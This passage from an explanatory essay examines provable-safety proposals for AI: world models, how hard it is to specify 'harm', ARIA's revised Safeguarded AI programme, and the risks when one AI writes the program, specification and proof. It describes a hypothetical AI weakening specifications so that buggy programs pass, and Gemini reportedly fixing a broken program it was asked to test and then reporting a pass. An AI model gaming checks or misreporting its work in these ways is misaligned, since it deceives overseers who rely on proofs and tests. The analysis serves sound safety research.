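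They also disagreed about physics. Dickson wrote that the sciences lack complete formal rules. Omohundro answered that physicists do have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, since the gaps concern things like black holes and the early universe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physics changes. For most safety questions, though, we probably lack other facts rather than laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

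Proponents give three general replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include estimates of its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works only if the designers estimate the uncertainty well. Second, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it lets a biologist dispute an assumption without understanding the proof. Third, an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so an accurate enough model must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an attacker's model has to be right about only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. People might also be unable to read the AI system's model, and so unable to audit it.

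### Narrow and broad properties

Miranda proposes that the verifier check the answer while the human checks whether the formal statement matches the real problem. How well this works depends on how much the human has to read.

*Memory safety*, for instance, means that a program never reads or writes memory outside the space reserved for it. For a list of n items numbered from 0, every access to item i must satisfy

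0 ≤ i < n.

The same rule applies to every such list, so experts can check it once, along with the formal description of the programming language and the processor. The rule doesn't cover what the program is for, so a memory-safe program can still send a patient's file to the wrong person.

A rule about access needs more local knowledge. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That rule is short, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, and someone who reads secrets from the computer's electrical signals may not count as having got in. They also recall that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorized launch was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock that opened only for that code would have met its specification, even though the code was easy to guess.

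"Causes no harm" is much broader. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition of harm based on causes. Every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and every situation has a default value, which is what one would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative would have led to a better one.

Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment that cures a patient but leaves her deaf in one ear, an outcome valued at 0.7. Another treatment would have cured her without that damage, an outcome valued at 0.9. If the default is 0.8, the system has harmed her under the definition. If the default is 0.6, because most patients with her illness do worse, it has not. The definition takes a few lines, but choosing the numbers is controversial. Somebody also has to supply such numbers for every situation the system may meet, along with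 a model of what each alternative would have caused. Dalrymple and colleagues call this "to put it mildly, a challenge".

| Property | What people have to write | Who can judge it | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | One short rule and a model of the language and processor | Experts in both, once for many programs | A crash or a break-in |
| Access rule | A short rule and a list of who may see what | The organisation that holds the data | Staff who can't get in complain, but an intruder may go unnoticed |
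| No listed pathogen | A rule for comparing sequences and a list of pathogens | Biologists, who must keep the list up to date | Customers report wrongly refused orders, but a missing pathogen may show only after someone makes it |
| Causes no harm | A definition, values for all outcomes and a model of everything the system may affect | Everyone affected, who may disagree | Perhaps only after the damage, and people may dispute that it was harm |

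In the second and third rows, people quickly notice only the mistakes that make the system too strict. A company that waits for complaints will therefore tend to loosen its rules and may never hear about the dangerous gaps.

The model needed to prove that a program "causes no harm" has no clear boundary if the program is connected to the internet. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's article imagined a program that sends an ordinary series of requests to a remote database and happens to trigger an unknown bug there. A proof that this can't happen would need a model that includes the code of every system the program might reach.

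Engineers can sometimes find a useful property between these extremes. Nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so nobody can prove that a car's vision system always recognises one. But engineers can specify that the whole car must not collide with anything. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such system-level specifications. Most people can judge a rule against collisions, though proof that the car follows it depends on a model of what the cameras miss.

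Miranda sees no reason in principle why anything people care about, including love, could not be expressed formally. He may be right, but his division of labour also requires a person to be able to read the result and recognise what they meant. A formal account of harm might be accurate but too long for anyone to check.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first. When it started in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

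The programme has since dropped the second of these aims. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new plan she wrote as the programme's director in May 2026, Ammann explains that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. AI has also advanced faster than the programme expected, so the programme has moved £18 million from training its own models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. It will now concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

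Cybersecurity suits formal verification because many of the properties are narrow and attackers can test the result. ARIA (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification", which is accurate, but somebody still has to judge the specification. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each team that builds a verified system can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a separate team will try to break in. A second round of applications closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions due by 30 November. Attacks by outsiders can reveal what the specification's writers overlooked, although a failed attack doesn't show that they overlooked nothing.

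Ammann's plan reports no finished demonstration from the programme. Its main precedent is HACMS, an earlier American military project in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The seL4 proof covers the kernel's behaviour, not the helicopter's flight. The AI-verified programs of 2026 also have narrow specifications. For example, lean-zip must restore compressed data, and con-leche must never accept a proof of "false".

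Ammann expects the judgment of specifications to become more important because, as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore paying for tools that help people state what they want and see edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how groups can agree on acceptable risks. Her plan includes monitors that compare a running system's observations with the world model, so that people could discover errors in the model before the guarantee fails.

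### One author for specification, program and proof

A specification can catch a mistake in a program because it is a second account of what someone wanted. If the same AI system writes both the program and the specification, it may put the same misunderstanding into both.

Suppose a clinic asks an AI system to delete the records of patients it has not seen for ten years. The system takes "seen" to mean that the patient came to the building. It writes a program that checks for visits, a specification that requires the same check, and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. The program then deletes the records of patients the clinic has been treating by telephone. If a receptionist had written the specification, she might have mentioned telephone appointments, and the proof would have failed.

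The author can also change the specification when a proof fails. Programmers do this too, but an AI system can try many more versions, and it may have learned in training that an accepted proof earns a reward. Imagine that it writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 contain a bug that a faithful specification would expose. It repairs 70 of them. For the other 30, it weakens the specification until the faulty program passes. All 1,000 programs now have valid certificates. If somebody had set the specifications beforehand and prevented the system from changing them, those 30 programs would have lacked proofs, and people would have known to check them.

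Dougherty and von Hippel, who work on verified AI-written software, warn that a capable prover may satisfy a request in a way that nobody intended. They once deliberately broke a sorting program and asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for it. Gemini corrected the program, ran its tests on the corrected version and reported that they passed. A system asked for a proof could similarly replace a complicated program with a simpler one and verify that instead. The proof would be valid, but the program that people run would still have its bugs. Dougherty and von Hippel continue their work despite such problems, and they think that better ways of drawing out and checking specifications are the most promising route.

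Training can make the problem worse. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a loop in which one model translates informal mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. If a statement has a proof and is as useful for proving other results as its informal counterpart, the loop counts it as a correct translation and trains on it. Requiring usefulness is sensible because trivial statements are rarely useful. But a statement with a missing condition is often easier to prove, as the Erdős problems showed, and can be very useful because it is too strong. The translator might therefore learn to leave out inconvenient conditions.

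Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof but not the proof checker. Who writes the specification matters at least as much, because the checker does not judge whether the specification is right. They assign the specification to people "assisted by AGI". If this means that the AI system drafts it and a person approves it, the protection is only as good as that person's checking, and people checked poorly in the experiments with robots and temporal logic.

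A second AI system could write the specification without seeing the program. This would restore some independence, though two similar systems may misread a request in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two candidates disagree. In the clinic example, one candidate might count telephone calls and the other might not. The receptionist would then see a patient whose record only one version would delete, and she could say whether it should be deleted without having to read either formula.

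A more cautious practice is for people to write the top-level statement themselves. One Lean user does this with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors are his own and, he hopes, random, rather than chosen by an AI system. This is feasible for a one-line theorem, and for memory safety, where people can reuse a rule that experts have already checked. But a specification of harm assigns a value to every outcome, so people would need AI to write most of it, and probably to help them read it.
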